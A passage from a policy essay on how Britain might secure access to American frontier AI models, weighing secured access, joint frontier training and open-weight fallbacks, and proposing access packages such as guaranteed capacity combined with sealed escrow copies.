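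The Centre is right about cost, but its article shows how hard access is to secure. It quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser on Trump's AI strategy, who expects American licensing to be "informal, with no consistent rules". Priority in such a system would last only as long as officials wanted it to. Australia also waited two months for Mythos Preview. If a leading model is four months ahead of open ones, a two-month wait uses up half of that lead.

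Governments can reduce this risk by using several suppliers. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Ito (2026) argues that a threat to withdraw a leading model is much less effective against a government that can quickly switch to another. He also wants governments to test models themselves. Ito, a former Japanese diplomat, co-founded the AI company Sakana AI, so he has a commercial interest in customers looking beyond the leading American companies.

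An ally's ability to switch between American models would not deter Washington from cutting off access, because Washington can keep more than one model from allied users at once, as it did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the last days of June. The ally needs at least one model that Washington cannot withhold, such as one whose open weights the ally has already downloaded.

Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized powers to build a frontier model together. Their best argument is economic. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it doesn't, so ten states that train together can split one bill. They count on five planned EU "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. At the computing rate used earlier for Isambard-AI, one such site could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in:

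5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

A joint project could therefore reach the frontier of 2025, but by 2027 the frontier will have moved. The memo projects that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, nearly as much as all the EU commitments it counts, which total just over €20 billion. That projection may be too low, because the memo assumes $1.15 billion for a leading training run in 2026, while its notes mention that Anthropic's chief executive expected $5–10 billion. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less, and that a partnership could focus on reliability, which high-value industries want and can't yet buy.

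Their evidence on talent is weaker than it looks. They find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes researchers born in Canada or France who now work in California, so it measures how many people a partnership could try to recruit but is weak evidence of how many would come.

The United States could also obstruct a joint project, which would need American chips. Stanford FSI warns that Washington might offer states separate deals to prevent them from forming an independent alternative. Privileged access in return for a promise not to train frontier models would be such a deal. If Britain accepted, the other partners would lose its money, computing power and researchers, and each would have to pay more.

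Britain should therefore settle early whether a promise not to train its own frontier models also covers joint ones. A promise that covers them would give up Britain's only realistic route to the frontier, so Britain should ask for much more in return. Washington may see no reason to offer anything in return for a promise that excludes them.

The third position, argued in Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), is that American control is strongest over models that American companies still host and weakest once the technology has spread. On this view, American leverage will last only if the capability gap stays large and allies find the terms credible. The article predicts that Washington will offer different countries different versions of the same models, and warns that unpredictable restrictions would push allies to develop alternatives.

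A gap of a few months already seems small for ordinary office work, but there is no sign that it is closing steadily. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. In cyber-security, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7, while Barry's October estimate is near the top of the newer range. An ally that delayed negotiations, hoping the American lead would vanish, could wait a long time and would still need American chips to run its open models.

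Chicago Policy Review adds that Europe would become more dependent if it turned to China's AI ecosystem. This argument is persuasive for hosted Chinese services and future Chinese models, but less so for weights already on a British server, which Beijing can't recall either. Britain would still have to check those weights for hidden faults.

If the American lead is likely to shrink, the United States should want a long commitment from Britain now, while Britain should prefer a short one. They could agree that the commitment lapses if open-weight models trail the models Britain receives by, say, two months or less, because privileged access would then be of little benefit. Britain's leverage may also fade. Stanford FSI suggests that a state may be able to use a bargaining asset only once before suppliers find ways around it. Britain would therefore do better to use its leverage to secure one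 durable agreement than a series of annual ones.

Of the three positions, secured access has the strongest case for everyday use, because nothing else gives a middle-sized state the newest models so cheaply. But it isn't enough by itself, and participants in Stanford FSI's workshop expected countries to combine assured access with a domestic fallback, which could be a modified foreign open model. That combination seems right for Britain whether or not it joins a larger project later.

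### Packages that do not fail together

A poor package would combine guaranteed capacity, a restricted version and hosted fine-tuning from the same developer. It would serve officials very well in normal times, but a single letter from the Commerce Department could end all three on the same evening. A recipient should look for forms that fail for different reasons and at different speeds.

For ordinary departments, guaranteed capacity works well alongside an open-weight model on the state's own servers. The hosted service performs best on most of the work, and the open model keeps essential services running if access is cut off. Early evaluation improves this combination because AISI could decide in advance which open model should replace the hosted one. The main weakness is that the supplier can still read queries sent to the hosted service. Departments could send sensitive documents only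 to the open model, but the answers would be somewhat worse.

Cyber defenders need a model closer to the frontier, so they should combine a restricted version with a sealed copy in escrow. The restricted version gives them the newest model without most of its filters. The sealed copy protects them during the first months of a cut-off, when its advantage over open models is greatest. Releasing the copy after three days would preserve nearly all of that advantage, whereas a 60-day wait would use up 29% to 50% of a lead lasting four to seven months. A deposit already seven months old might be no better than an open model.

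An intelligence service could combine an air-gapped installation with the right to fine-tune the model there, so that its secret files stay in the building. The supplier would have to provide a key that works without further approval, or the service would lose its tuned model at the next expiry date. The installed model would probably be older than the hosted one, but tuning might make up some of the difference on narrow tasks. The service should also tune an open model on the same files, so that it has a replacement that needs no American licence.

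If Washington would grant only two forms of access, guaranteed capacity and a sealed copy would probably be the best pair for Britain. The first covers daily use, and the second gives Britain several months to move its most important work to other models. The supplier might be more willing to accept a sealed copy than readable custody because the weights would stay encrypted unless someone broke the agreement.

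None of these packages teaches people to train frontier models. Britain could ask for that separately, for example by negotiating places for its researchers on American training teams. Those places would also need legal protection, because the June order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they worked on.
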